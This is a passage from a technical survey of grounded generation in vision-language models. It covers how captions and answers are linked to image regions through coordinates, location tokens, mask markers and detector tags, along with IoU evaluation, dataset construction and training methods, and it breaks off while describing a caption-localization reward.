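# Grounded generation: linking a model's captions and answers to supporting image regions

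## What a link between words and an image region claims

In grounded generation, a model produces text about an image and links parts of the text to parts of the image. A system that writes "a man in an orange hat" may also return the corners of a rectangle around the man. A system that answers a question about an annual report may return the page and table row that contain the figure. These links identify what the words refer to, which matters for robots and for programs that operate a screen. They also offer evidence that a person can check without searching the whole image. A system can identify the right man every time and still give poor evidence for its statements about him.

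Vision-language models take images and text as input and produce text. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a design close to that of many current models. Software resizes the image so that both sides are multiples of 28 pixels. A vision encoder then cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a list of numbers describing each patch. A small adapter network merges every two-by-two block of patches into a visual token, which has the same numerical form as the language model's word inputs. Each visual token covers 28 by 28 pixels, so an image of 1,120 by 840 pixels becomes 1,200 visual tokens. The language model receives these along with the tokens of the user's text, which are words or pieces of words. It writes its reply one token at a time, computing each from all the tokens before it.

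This procedure doesn't record which image patches influenced which words, so linking words to a region requires something more. One common method is to train the model to write positions as text. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit, 2025) gives the example of a region written as the four numbers 142, 67, 298, 134, which the model produces digit by digit like any other text.

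Those four numbers describe a box, a rectangle fixed by two opposite corners. A mask marks the individual pixels that belong to an object, following its outline. The model in *Xiaomi-Lens-0 Technical Report* (2026) produces masks by writing a special marker into its reply. The model's internal state at that marker, which depends on the image, the instruction and the reply so far, becomes the query from which the system predicts one mask. On document pages, the region is often a layout element such as a paragraph, table or figure. A program called a layout parser divides the page into these elements, which can contain more than the relevant evidence. *DocAttriBench* (2026), a benchmark for questions about documents, uses prompts that require the box of the entire paragraph or table even when only part of it is evidence, so the box for a question about one cell covers the whole table.

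### What the system receives and what it must produce

In phrase grounding, the system receives a phrase and looks for the image region it describes. In *Flickr30k Entities*, Plummer, Wang and colleagues (2015) give the system an image, a caption that accurately describes it, and one phrase from that caption, and the system must predict a box for the phrase. Because the caption is assumed to be accurate, the task doesn't test whether the words are true.

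In grounded captioning, the system writes the description itself and links phrases in it to image regions, so either the description or the links can be wrong. For example, a caption may call an orange hat red but draw an accurate box around it.

In region-cited answering, a system answers a user's question and cites one or more regions as the reason for its answer. The region need not depict anything the answer names. For example, the answer may be a number and the region a bar in a chart. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models on this task with PDFs that average 40.6 pages. It uses the term "attribution hallucination" for cases where a model gives the correct answer but cites the wrong region. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (Liu, Zhang and Xiao, 2026) uses the term in the same sense.

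### Intersection over union

The usual measure of whether a region is in the right place is intersection over union (IoU). It divides the area that two regions share by the area that they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) runs from 0, for regions that do not overlap, to 1, for identical ones. Suppose the reference box runs from (100, 100) to (200, 200) and the predicted box from (120, 100) to (220, 200). Each has an area of 10,000 pixels. Their overlap is 80 pixels wide and 100 high, or 8,000 pixels. Together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000 pixels, so the IoU is 8,000 / 12,000, or about 0.67. Many benchmarks count a prediction as correct if its IoU exceeds 0.5, as it does here.

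The same formula works for masks, counting individual pixels. However, a small shift can lower the score much more for thin shapes. Shifting a box 10 pixels sideways from a reference 100 pixels square still gives an IoU of 0.82, but the same shift on a chart bar 20 pixels wide and 200 tall gives 0.33, which fails at the usual threshold. *Show Me the Answer* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with dashboards, where well-aligned boxes around small or elongated targets could still score low, and adds measures based on the distance between box centres and on box shape.

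### From finding phrases to writing them

Several systems before 2015 matched words to image regions, but as Plummer and colleagues point out, they treated the matches as hidden variables inside a captioning or retrieval model and did not evaluate them. Flickr30k Entities supplied hand-drawn boxes for the phrases in its captions. In the same year, *Grounding of Textual Phrases in Images by Reconstruction* (Rohrbach et al., 2015) introduced GroundeR, a model that can learn phrase grounding without such boxes.

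GroundeR is based on the idea that the right region for a phrase is one from which the phrase could be reconstructed. A separate program proposes 100 candidate boxes for each image. One network encodes the phrase, another encodes each box as a feature vector $v_i$, and a third scores how well each box fits the phrase. The model turns the scores into weights $\alpha_i$ that sum to one and computes the weighted average $v = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$. Another network is trained to regenerate the phrase from $v$ alone. Weight on irrelevant boxes makes this harder, so training tends to shift the weight to relevant ones. At test time, the model skips the reconstruction step and predicts the box with the largest weight. Where labelled boxes exist, a second loss, $L_{att}$, penalises weight on other boxes. The total loss is then $L = \lambda L_{att} + L_{rec}$, where $L_{rec}$ is the reconstruction loss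 and $\lambda$ sets the importance of the labels.

On Flickr30k Entities, GroundeR placed 28.94% of phrases correctly (IoU above 0.5) without any phrase-to-box labels. Training on the labels alone gave 47.81%, and combining labels with reconstruction gave 48.38%. Most of the gain required few labels, since 3.12% of them already brought accuracy to 42.32%. The 28.94% result still depended on box labels indirectly, because its image features came from a network trained for object detection on a separate set of boxes. With features from a plain image classifier, accuracy was 24.66%. Accuracy also varied by type of phrase. Trained without phrase-to-box labels, the model correctly placed 44.32% of phrases about people but only 0.96% of those about body parts. The GroundeR paper suggests that the model may confuse people with their parts. The training signal would do little to correct this, because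 a box around a whole person may well contain enough to regenerate a phrase about a hand.

GroundeR is given the phrase in both training and testing, but a captioner must select regions before it has produced the word. Some early grounded captioners wrote sentence templates with slots tied to particular regions, then filled the slots with the output of an object detector. Others trained the captioner's attention (the weights it places on regions as it writes) against hand-drawn boxes. *Learning to Generate Grounded Visual Captions without Localization Supervision* (Ma, Kalantidis and colleagues, 2019) applied reconstruction to captioning. The model writes a caption, locates each word it has written, and must then reproduce the reference caption from the located regions. This raised the score for object words that were both correct and correctly located, averaged over object classes, from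 4.08 to 4.98 out of 100. The same base model trained with boxes scored 8.44. All three scores are low partly because the captioners produced at most about 45% of the annotated object words.

They said they wanted to know whether a captioner uses the right image regions to produce its words or relies on patterns learned from the training captions. Their score measured only how closely the model's attention matched boxes drawn by people. That substitution was defensible because attention affects which words such a model chooses. It is much riskier when a model writes four box coordinates after an answer, because the coordinates may have no connection to how the model produced the answer.

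### Four properties and one bar

In an invented example, a page from a ferry company's annual report has a bar chart of traffic by year, with the year under each bar and a label such as "420,000 passengers" above it. A table further down repeats the figures, and a sentence in the text mentions the total for 2023. Someone asks how many passengers travelled in 2023, and the system correctly answers 420,000. The benchmark's reference evidence, the region it counts as correct, is a box 40 pixels wide and 240 high around the 2023 bar and its two labels.

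**Localization accuracy** is how well the cited region matches that reference. If the system cites the 2023 row of the table, the IoU is zero because whoever built the benchmark chose the chart as the reference. Yet the row establishes the answer, the system read the number there, and a person can check it quickly. Often, more than one region would be a reasonable reference. When two annotators reviewed samples from *RefChartQA* (2025), a set of chart questions with boxes on the supporting elements, they sometimes found more than one valid region. For a stacked bar, one person might mark the legend entry and another the whole bar.

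Now suppose the system's box includes the bar and the year but cuts off the top 20 pixels, where the label is. The IoU is 0.92, an excellent score, but the number is missing from the box. The link fails on **support**, which is whether the region's content is enough to establish the statement. It keeps the other properties, because covering the box would hide the year and disrupt the answer, and a person who sees the box drawn on the full page will read the label just above it. *SciEGQA* (2025), a dataset of questions about scientific papers, describes the same fault in real predictions, where valid boxes leave out a caption, a legend or a table note.

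Support and localization can conflict. If the benchmark had drawn its reference box tightly around the bar alone, 20 pixels by 200, a box that also included both labels would score 0.42 and count as a miss. *ChartLens* (2025), which looks for the chart elements behind an existing response, requires the regions to be relevant, to cover all the needed evidence together, and to exclude the rest of the chart. The last two requirements constrain each other, since a box around the entire page would meet the coverage requirement but not the exclusion one.

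Regions also support statements in different ways. In *VisProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) label each cited region as quotation, compression or inference. Reading 420,000 off the label is quotation. Condensing several stated facts into one is compression. Saying that traffic grew by a fifth since 2021 is inference, because it requires comparing two bars and doing the arithmetic. Of the 8,523 regions in their dataset, about 77% are quotation and 20% inference. Inference takes more work to check, but the box alone doesn't show when that work is needed.

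A model can find the right region of an image and still answer incorrectly. *What do MLLMs know about 'Waldo'?* (2026) reports a test in which models chose one of four marked boxes and answered a question about a crowded scene. When they chose the correct box, they answered correctly only 34.8% to 53.3% of the time, depending on the model.

**Faithfulness** is whether the model relied on the cited region to produce the statement. On the ferry page, suppose the system took its answer from the sentence in the text and then drew a box around the bar and its labels. The box is in the right place, supports the answer and helps a person check it, but it misrepresents where the answer came from. Looking at the box can't reveal this, so evidence has to come from the model's behaviour, for instance from a masking test, which covers the region and repeats the question.

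Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) describe this difference for text in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They consider a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. The model may have used the document, or it may have learned the answer in training and then searched for a matching document, which they call post-rationalization. The output is identical in both cases. In their experiments, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. Their formal definition requires a faithful citation to support the answer and to have causally influenced it. It is more practical to use "faithfulness" to mean reliance alone, because a model can rely heavily on a region that doesn't support its answer, and that is a different fault with a different remedy.

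Models that give better answers do not seem to cite more faithfully. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compares three text-search agents, trained by reinforcement learning to give verifiably correct answers, with the models they started from. Across four datasets, eleven of the twelve comparisons showed no clear change in post-rationalization, and the twelfth showed slightly more of it. Post-hoc grounding, where a system finds a region only after the statement has been written, can be faithful in this sense only by luck, though the region may still be good evidence for the statement.

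The remaining property is **usefulness to a checker**, which is whether the link helps a person tell a right answer from a wrong one. Suppose the ferry system reads the 2023 bar and draws a box around it and both labels, but the viewing software shows the crop as a thumbnail in which 420,000 and 470,000 look the same. The region is accurate, sufficient and faithful, but it doesn't help the person check the answer. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations of an AI system's advice are useful only to the extent that they let the person verify it.

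Measuring whether a justification helps people judge answers takes some care. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, note that if a model is right on 90% of questions, a person who accepts every answer scores 90% without reading any justification. They therefore sort answers into four groups, by whether the answer is right and whether a rater judged it correctly from the answer alone, and give the groups equal weight when averaging the accuracy of raters who see the justification. Accepting every answer then scores 50%. In their small study of competition mathematics, 19 undergraduates judged 83.6% of answers correctly without the model's written reasoning and 80.9% with it. A box on a chart may well be easier to check than a page of algebra, but the same test applies, and the box has to help readers catch wrong answers. If the ferry system wrongly writes 470,000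 and boxes the 2023 bar, a reader can see the mistake at once, provided the bar's label is legible. If it boxes the whole chart, the reader has to find the bar first, and some readers won't look for it.

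## Choosing how the text points at the image

To link words to a region, a model has to output something that a program can use to locate the region. It can write coordinates as ordinary text, location tokens added to its vocabulary, or a marker that a second network turns into a mask. Any of these lets it point anywhere in the image. It can also name a number drawn on the image or an object from a detector's list, but then it can point only at regions that another program has already found.

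### Coordinates written as ordinary text

Suppose the ferry company's page from the earlier example is an image 1,120 pixels wide and 1,500 high. A region-cited answer could look like this:

```
{"answer": "420,000",
 "evidence": {"x_min": 412, "y_min": 530, "x_max": 448, "y_max": 690}}
```

The four numbers are positions on a grid that runs from 0 to 1,000 in each direction, whatever the size of the image. A program multiplies the x values by 1.12 and the y values by 1.5 to get a box about 40 pixels wide and 240 high. The model needs no new parts or vocabulary, but it has to learn from examples which digits correspond to which place in an image.

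Several leading developers document this form for their current models. Meta's *Image understanding*, which covers the Muse Spark models, and Google's *Image understanding*, which covers Gemini, both use the 0-to-1,000 grid and show prompts that ask for boxes in JSON, a text format for structured data. The evaluation prompts in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) also ask for JSON boxes. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, Claude returns pixel positions rather than grid positions. Meta, Google and Anthropic all present this as a way to locate things a user asks for. The "evidence" field above is the builder's own addition, but Muse Spark should accept it because, in Meta's documentation, the prompt defines the coordinate fields.

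The conventions differ enough to cause errors. Meta's sample boxes put x first and Google's put y first, so Gemini's box for the ferry bar would read 530, 412, 690, 448. A program that expects x first will draw a wide, flat box above the bar and to its right. No syntax check will catch the mistake, because every number is in range and the corners are in the right order. Gemini writes each mask as a polygon, a list of points along the outline, with x first, even though the box in the same reply puts y first. An earlier version of Google's *Image understanding* described the masks as images encoded in text, with a value from 0 to 255 for each pixel, so code written for one format would fail on the other.

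Claude's pixel positions refer to the image after resizing, and by default Anthropic's software shrinks large images without an error message. An A4 scan of 1,075 by 1,520 pixels becomes 924 by 1,307 on models with the standard resolution limit, which puts the centre of the page at (462, 653.5). A program that draws this point on the original scan without rescaling puts it about 75 pixels too far left and 106 too high, enough to miss a 40-pixel bar. The same scan keeps its original size on models with the higher limit, so switching models can shift every box. Anthropic recommends resizing images before sending them and offers a setting that rejects oversized images.

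Other faults are easy to detect. *Vlaser* (2025), which describes a model for controlling robots, gives two examples in its instructions for filtering training data: a point at (1500, 2000) on a 0-to-1,000 grid, and a box with coordinates 100, 200, 50, 300, whose right edge is left of its left edge. Meta warns that an object touching the border may get a value such as 1001, and advises moving that value back to the edge of the image. This is sensible for 1001, but doing the same to 1500 would hide a real failure.

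When a phrase refers to several regions, the model writes several boxes. In a training sample from Shapourian and colleagues, the reply for knives gives the number 2 and then two boxes, (0, 133, 423, 260) and (0, 370, 25, 510). Special markers at the start and end of each box make it easier to extract from running prose than bare numbers would be.

A grid of 1,000 steps can place an edge to within about a pixel on the ferry page, but models are seldom that accurate. *Hi-Token* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports results on RefCOCO, a set of photographs with short descriptions that each pick out one object. GLM-4.6V, a model with 106 billion parameters, reached an IoU of 0.5 on 88.5% of descriptions but 0.95 on only 32.9%. The figures for Qwen2.5-VL-72B were 70.4% and 8.1%. A builder who needs a whole label inside the box should probably add a margin.

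### Location tokens

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Kosmos-2*, added 1,024 tokens to the vocabulary of a Microsoft model, one for each cell of a 32-by-32 grid over the image. Two tokens make a box, one for its top left corner and one for its bottom right. The box follows the phrase it belongs to, much as a web address follows its link text in Markdown. With the special tokens put into words, their example reads:

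```
It (box: location 44, location 863) seats next to
a campfire (box: location 4, location 1007)
```

A separator token goes between boxes when a phrase has more than one. The new location tokens start with random values, so the model has to learn from its training data where each one lies in the image, including which cells are neighbours. A typical malformed output is a box with only one location token, which Peng and colleagues counted as a wrong answer.

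The grid is coarse. Kosmos-2 works on images of 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell covers 7 by 7 pixels, and the program puts each corner of a box at the centre of a cell. On the ferry page, a cell would be 35 pixels wide, so the 40-pixel box around the bar would come out either 35 or 70 pixels wide. The coarse grid matters less for people and dogs. On Flickr30k Entities, the model placed 78.7% of phrases with an IoU above 0.5, without having trained on that dataset.

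Later models use finer tokens. *GroundAnything* (2026) has one token for each coordinate value from 0 to 999. Its data orders boxes by their left edge, so a phrase with several regions has one correct order, and its validation step rejects reversed boxes, boxes with no area and values off the grid. The tokens for 323 and 324 have nothing in common, however, so the model has to learn each from its own examples. Ordinary digit tokens are reused across numbers, but the model then has to work out from context whether a 3 means 300 or 3, and whether it belongs to x or y. Hi-Token has 60 tokens, each for one digit in one decimal place on one axis, and uses twelve of them per box.

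In the *Hi-Token* experiments, Zhu and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter model on 80,000 samples with each vocabulary. On RefCOCO, whole-value tokens gave a mean IoU of 58.3 out of 100 and digit tokens gave 72.4. Tuning the learning rate, schedule and starting values for the whole-value tokens raised their result to 68.5, so most of the original gap came from the training recipe.

Evidence is mixed on whether either kind of location token works better than plain text coordinates. *Grounding Everything in Tokens for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) cites results in which tokens for single coordinate values did worse than text. In its own reinforcement learning runs, models learned faster with tokens for two-dimensional grid cells, like those in Kosmos-2, than with text. *PhysMoE* (2026) represents a whole position with one token. It calculates the token's embedding, the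 list of numbers the language model receives, by interpolating in the vision encoder's own table of positions, which avoids rounding to a cell. If a model already writes usable text coordinates, there is little reason to retrain it with new tokens unless the extra digits make replies too slow.

### A marker that a second network turns into a mask

Rasheed, Maaz and colleagues (2023), in *GLaMM*, added a segmentation marker to the vocabulary. The model writes it after each phrase that should have a mask:

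```
A man (mask) and a boy (mask) sit on a bench (mask)
next to an old white car (mask)
```

Further tokens show where each phrase begins and ends. All the markers are the same token, so the mask depends on the model's internal state there, as in Xiaomi-Lens-0. Write $l_{seg}$ for that state, a list of numbers from the language model's last layer. A small network $g$ converts this list into a query for a pixel decoder $\mathcal{P}$, and a separate encoder $\mathcal{V}$ processes the image $x$:

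$$M = \mathcal{P}\big(g(l_{seg}),\, \mathcal{V}(x)\big)$$

The result $M$ has a 1 for each pixel inside the mask and a 0 for each pixel outside. The encoder and decoder are based on SAM (Segment Anything), a model that outlines objects. Training has to teach the language model to put enough information in $l_{seg}$ to identify the object, and teach $g$ to translate $l_{seg}$.

A mask's finer outline adds little when the region is a table row. A phrase such as "two boys" gets one marker and therefore one mask, which can cover both boys but doesn't separate them. Faulty output is also harder to recognise than with coordinates. A program can check for a missing marker or phrase boundary, but the decoder produces a mask for every marker, even if the object isn't in the image, and that mask has the same format as a good one.

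*GenSeg-R1* (2026) handles absent objects by having the model give locations as text. For each object, a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL model writes the coordinates of a box and of two points inside the object, and SAM 2 turns these into a mask. If the object is missing, the model writes a "no target" value and the program draws nothing. If there are several objects, the program merges their masks, but the text still lists each box separately.

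GLaMM's design also limits how far its masks can serve as evidence, because its language model and mask decoder use separate image encoders. The language model receives the image as 256 visual tokens, and it may be unable to read a small label that the mask decoder outlines sharply.

### Numbers drawn on the image

Meta used both inserted coordinates and drawn marks in the training data for its Llama 3 models. Both versions started from a noun phrase in a text and a box or mask in the image. In one, Meta inserted the coordinates into the text between special tokens, as fractions of the image's width and height. In the other, it drew the box or mask on the image with a mark and used the mark in the text. An invented example shows the difference:

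```
a man in an orange hat (0.14, 0.07, 0.30, 0.83)
a man in an orange hat (mark 3)
```

When a program has drawn numbered regions on the image, the model has to read each number and work out which region it belongs to, but it doesn't have to produce a position. The link is as precise as the regions the program drew. A phrase that refers to several regions gets several numbers, and a number that isn't on the image is easy to reject.

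A segmentation program or layout parser has to run first to place the marks, and the model can't cite a region that this step missed. The marks also cover part of the image. A number on top of the 2023 ferry bar could hide the label that answers the question, and on a chart full of numbers, a model might mistake a mark for data.

### Tags that name detected objects

Oliveira, Teodoro and Martins de Matos (2025), in *GroundCap*, leave the image clean and give the model a list. A segmentation program finds up to 40 objects, and the system numbers them roughly in reading order, from top to bottom and left to right. The captioning model receives the image along with each object's ID, class and box. It then writes tags around phrases, with separate types for objects, actions and locations. Part of a sample caption, with the tags simplified, reads:

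```
a bald man (object: person-0) frowns (action: frown, person-0)
... near the walls (location: wall-0, wall-1, wall-2)
```

The real tags use angle brackets and the names gdo, gda and gdl. A phrase with several regions lists several IDs, as "the walls" does here. Walls and sky don't fit neatly in a single box, so the system divides such areas into up to six boxes. It aims to cover at least 90% of the area, with no more than 30% of the boxes' area falling outside it. An action points to whoever performs it. When the caption later mentions "the man's expression", the same ID shows that this is the same man. If the format only gave coordinates, a program would have to compare boxes to establish this.

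The model has to learn the tag syntax and match its words to the list of detected objects. A program can detect a tag with no class or an ID that isn't on the list, but it can't easily tell when a tag encloses the wrong words. Detector errors also carry over into the caption. If the detector labels a cat as a dog, a caption that calls it a dog will still have a valid tag.

A model given a list of detected objects may still mention others. Oliveira and colleagues fine-tuned Pixtral-12B on their captions (a later section describes the data) and tested it on 10,000 images. The model's captions referred to nearly all the detected objects, with a recall of 0.95, but precision was only 0.61 because they often mentioned objects that the detector hadn't found.

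### Before, with or after the text

Each token can depend only on earlier ones, so the answer can depend on a box only if the model outputs the box first. *Spatial Latent Reasoning for Embodied Reference Understanding* (2026) surveys methods of this kind, including Visual CoT (a dataset with boxes for intermediate reasoning steps) and systems that crop the image and inspect the crop before answering. Even when the box comes first, the answer may not depend on it, because the whole image usually remains in the model's input.

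Other systems produce regions along with the text. The training prompt in *iVGR* (2026) requires a box whenever the model's reasoning refers to a particular object, and *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026) trains models to include points or boxes in each reasoning step. Kosmos-2 and GLaMM write each phrase before its region, so the region can affect later words but not the phrase itself.

The order of pointing and writing matters for counting. In the knife sample, the model writes the number 2 before drawing either box. Meta's prompt for Muse Spark has the model point at every instance and then write the total. Meta reports that this works far better than asking only for a number when objects are crowded or overlapping.

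Rasheed and colleagues describe an early system for post-hoc grounding, BuboGPT, which ran a ready-made grounding model and matched its boxes to the reply. *Atomic Visual Entailment* (Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds, 2026) uses a longer chain to decide whether an image supports a sentence, contradicts it or leaves it open. Two vision-language models judge the sentence under several prompts, producing twelve candidate labels, each with a written justification. A small classifier then predicts the final label from the candidate labels, their scores and how far they agree. It does not receive the image, the sentence or the justifications.

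The system finds the box last, after choosing the label. It takes a justification from a candidate that gave the final label, and another language model extracts a phrase of at most six words from it. Grounding DINO, a detector that accepts text queries, then searches the image for that phrase. For the sentence "A skater is being photographed", the label was contradiction and the phrase was "person on bicycle". The extractor returns no phrase if the only evidence is that something is absent, and the system doesn't look for a box if the label is neutral.

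The boxes were usually accurate when the phrase matched an annotated object, which happened in 82.1% of a sample of 5,000 cases. In 83.7% of those matches, the top box had an IoU above 0.5. Vethiappan and colleagues point out that the annotations mark phrases from captions, not evidence for a label, so these figures measure localization and only approximate how often the evidence is right.

They also describe the system as locating the evidence behind its prediction, which claims too much. A box around the cyclist supports the label, because anyone can see that the person is on a bicycle. But Grounding DINO received only the image and three words, and it would have returned the same box if someone had guessed those words without looking at the photograph. The box therefore can't show what the label depended on. Here the box is even further removed from the prediction, because the classifier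 that chose the label never received the justification the phrase came from.

Post-hoc grounding leaves the answer unchanged, so adding boxes can't make the answer worse. It also works with models that don't output coordinates.

### A comparison for builders

With a hosted model, text coordinates are the natural starting point because they need no training and can mark any region. If a reliable detector or layout parser is available, having the model choose from its regions avoids the model's errors in drawing edges. For printed text, the model can instead quote a passage, which a program then finds on the page. With any of these forms, if the model gives the region before the answer, the region can influence the answer, and a masking test can check whether it did.

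| Form | What limits precision | Several regions for one phrase | Faults to check for | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text coordinates | The model's accuracy | List of boxes | Reversed corners, values off the grid, swapped axes, wrong image size | Hosted models, arbitrary regions |
| Location tokens | Cell size and the model's accuracy | List of boxes | Missing or reversed corners | Custom training where short output matters |
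| Marker and mask decoder | The decoder and the query it receives | One merged mask in GLaMM | Missing marker, mask for an absent object | Irregular outlines, custom training |
| Numbers drawn on the image | The program that drew the regions | List of numbers | Number not on the image, mark hiding evidence | Images with clear candidate regions and room for marks |
| Tags for detected objects | The detector | List of IDs | Unknown ID, tag around the wrong words | Captions that mention the same object repeatedly |
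| Separate detector afterwards | The detector and the extracted phrase | Several boxes from one query | No box, or a box on the wrong object | Adding checkable regions to finished text |

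## Collecting phrase and region pairs and training on them

To learn any of these output forms, a model needs examples that show which region belongs to which phrase. People can make these pairs by hand, and programs can make far more of them but with more mistakes. Some training methods, however, need only captions without regions or regions without captions.

### Pairs made by people

Plummer and colleagues describe in detail the work of annotating Flickr30k Entities by hand. The dataset starts from 31,783 photographs, mostly of people and animals, with five captions each. A program split the captions into 513,644 short noun phrases, so "a man in an orange hat" became "a man" and "an orange hat".

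Many of the phrases refer to the same thing, because five people described each photograph. Crowd workers compared phrases from different captions and judged whether they had the same referent. If A matched B and B matched C, workers could skip comparing A with C. In a trial on 200 images, this shortcut, with a recheck of contradictory answers, avoided a third of the comparisons and still reproduced 96.4% of the correct links. Across the whole dataset, the phrases formed 244,035 groups, each with a shared referent.

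Workers then drew boxes once per group, working from its longest phrase, which was assumed to be the most specific. In separate tasks, they decided whether the phrase needed a box, drew one, judged whether it was tight, and checked whether any were missing. "Two people" gets two boxes, while a crowd whose members are hard to tell apart gets one. The finished dataset has 275,775 boxes.

Drawing boxes was slow and hard to do well. Workers took an average of 134 seconds to draw a batch of five, which comes to about 2,000 hours for the boxes in the final dataset, before any checking. Automatic checks rejected 38% of drawing jobs and 53% of box-quality jobs until Plummer and colleagues restricted the work to people who had done well on 30 test items.

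A check found errors in under 1% of phrases and under 1% of groups, but there are over 16 phrases per image, so about 8% of images contain an error. These figures count badly split phrases and wrong links between phrases, but not poorly fitting boxes. The captions for one photograph describe the same instrument as "a strange pipe", "a tube" and "an electrical instrument". Workers failed to link these phrases, and the box for "a tube" was too small for the software to merge it with the others.

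Later datasets reuse this work. For GLaMM's fine-tuning set of about 214,000 pairs, Rasheed and colleagues took the Flickr30k captions and boxes and converted the boxes to masks with a segmentation program. *Vision-Language Grounding as Bidirectional Concept Correspondence* (2026) also trains on masks derived from existing boxes. These masks have crisp outlines, but if a box was drawn around the wrong object, its mask will cover the wrong object.

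GLaMM's set also includes about 1,000 training samples in which annotators refined the phrases to match the masks. Without these samples, the share of reference masks that the model recovered with a suitable phrase fell from 40.8% to 38.0%.

### Pairs made by programs

For Kosmos-2, Peng and colleagues started with web images and their captions. From "a dog in a field of flowers", a parser extracts "a dog", "a field" and "flowers". The pipeline drops abstract words such as "time" and "freedom". The GLIP detector then searches the image for each remaining phrase, and the pipeline keeps boxes with a confidence score above 0.65. If no box remains, it discards the image. Finally, it expands "a dog" to "a dog in a field of flowers", assigns the dog's box to the full phrase, and drops the shorter phrases inside it. That box locates the dog but may show too little of the field to support the rest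 of the phrase.

GLaMM's pretraining data starts from images without captions. Several detectors propose boxes, and the pipeline keeps a box only if at least two other detectors also found it. Other models add attributes and relations between objects, and a language model writes captions from this inventory. An automatic check then compares the objects mentioned in each caption with the inventory, without using the image, and any caption that mentions an object missing from the inventory is rewritten. Rasheed and colleagues describe the labels as noisy.

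Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DenseWorld-1M*, describe objects one at a time. They found that models often described the wrong object when given only a crowded image with the target marked. Their pipeline therefore shows the model a crop of the object first, then the full image with the object marked. A second model removes inconsistent descriptions, and a last step merges the rest into one caption.

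This takes about 5.8 minutes per high-resolution image on one A100 graphics processor. At that rate, the 600,000 images labelled this way would take about 58,000 processor-hours. Li and colleagues then trained two smaller models on the results, which cut the time to about 1.6 minutes per image for the remaining 400,000.

Oliveira and colleagues combined automatic labelling with human correction in GroundCap, which uses frames from 77 films. A detector first lists the objects in each frame. The Pixtral model then describes the frame and a crop of each object, and merges the descriptions into a tagged caption. A program compares the tags with the detector's list and computes F1, a score that combines precision and recall. If F1 is below 0.9, the program sends the model a list of objects to add or remove, and the model tries again, up to ten times.

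People then revised 344 captions. They could correct the text and its tags but not the detector's boxes. Raters gave the revised captions 4.34 out of 5 for overall quality, against 4.07 for the automatic ones. Further fine-tuning on the revised captions barely changed the model's F1, which went from 0.70 to 0.69. But F1 measures agreement with the detector, so correcting the detector's mistakes doesn't raise it.

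| Dataset | Images | Regions | Text | Human correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 data | 91 million | 137 million boxes | 115 million phrases | None |
| GLaMM pretraining data | 11 million | 810 million masks | 33 million captions | None |
| DenseWorld-1M | 1 million | 23.6 million masks | 23.1 million object descriptions, plus image captions | None |
| GroundCap | 52,016 | Up to 40 objects per image | 52,016 captions | 344 captions |

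All four consist of photographs or film frames. Building a training set for documents also requires deciding which region counts as evidence, a problem that a later section covers.

Sample checks of similar pipelines indicate roughly how often automatic pairs are wrong. *AgroGround* (2026), which adds boxes to questions about crop diseases and pests, reports that all boxes were correct in 62 of 100 audited images. In *A Scene Language Model for Open-Vocabulary Scene Mapping* (2026), a person judged 84.8% of labelled objects correct for the pipeline's sparse proposals and 68.6% for its dense ones. The person judged each object at a single point, so a badly fitting outline could still pass. *VoCap* (2025) reports that, in automatic descriptions of 50 objects in videos, 12.0% of the categories, 12.4% of the properties and 15.5% of the actions were wrong.

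Rates per image and per object aren't comparable. If an image has nine boxes and each has a 95% chance of being right, all nine will be right only about 63% of the time.

The AgroGround audit also found that the detector's confidence was only weakly related to box quality, so its pipeline filters boxes by size and shape instead. Kosmos-2 and GroundCap rely on confidence thresholds. Their detectors and images differ from AgroGround's, but a builder should still check a sample by hand before trusting such a threshold.

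### Training on complete pairs

Kosmos-2 treats a caption and its location tokens as one sequence and learns to predict each token from those before it. Training took about a day on 256 GPUs. GLaMM learns text the same way, with an additional loss that compares predicted and reference masks pixel by pixel and by overall overlap. It trains for 35,000 steps on the large, automatically annotated dataset, then 5,000 on the smaller, cleaner one.

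Both procedures take the reference region as correct. If it marks the wrong dog, training penalises the model for choosing the right one.

### Captions without regions

The 2019 method of Ma and colleagues, which reconstructs a caption from the regions of its words, needs no boxes for those words, though a detector still supplies 100 candidate regions per image. A localizer finds the region for each word. It receives only that word, so the earlier words can't influence its choice. It gives region $n$ the weight

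$$\beta_n = \mathrm{softmax}_n\big((W e)^\top r_n\big)$$

where $e$ represents the word, $r_n$ represents the region, and $W$ is a learned matrix. The softmax makes the weights sum to one. During reconstruction, these weights replace the captioner's own attention. Writing and reconstruction share their parameters, so practice with better regions in reconstruction can improve attention in writing. The localizer is not needed after training.

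By the end of training, the localizer's accuracy was 20.4%, only slightly higher than the 19.3% of the captioner's attention, which it was meant to improve. Human judges preferred the new method's region for 28.1% of words and the original's for 24.8%, and rated the rest about equal. Forcing the attention to match the localizer removed the gain, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the localizer's inaccurate predictions early in training. Training with boxes worked much better than this method for common objects, but its advantage shrank for rare ones, which have few boxes to learn from.

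### Regions without captions

In *Actor as Its Own Critic*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) present CycleGRPO, which starts with a region and asks a model to describe it. The same model then receives the description without the region and tries to find the region again. A good description should let the model find the original region, so the method needs no reference captions.

For a region $M$, the model writes $G$ captions and makes $K$ attempts to locate each one. Let $s_{i,k}$ be the IoU between $M$ and the region found on attempt $k$ for caption $i$. The caption's reward is the average over its attempts:

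$$R_i^{\mathrm{cap}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_{i,k}$$

Each attempt's localization reward is its IoU multiplied by the caption's reward:

$$R_{i,k}^{\mathrm{loc}} = R_i^{\mathrm{cap}} \cdot s_{i,k}$$

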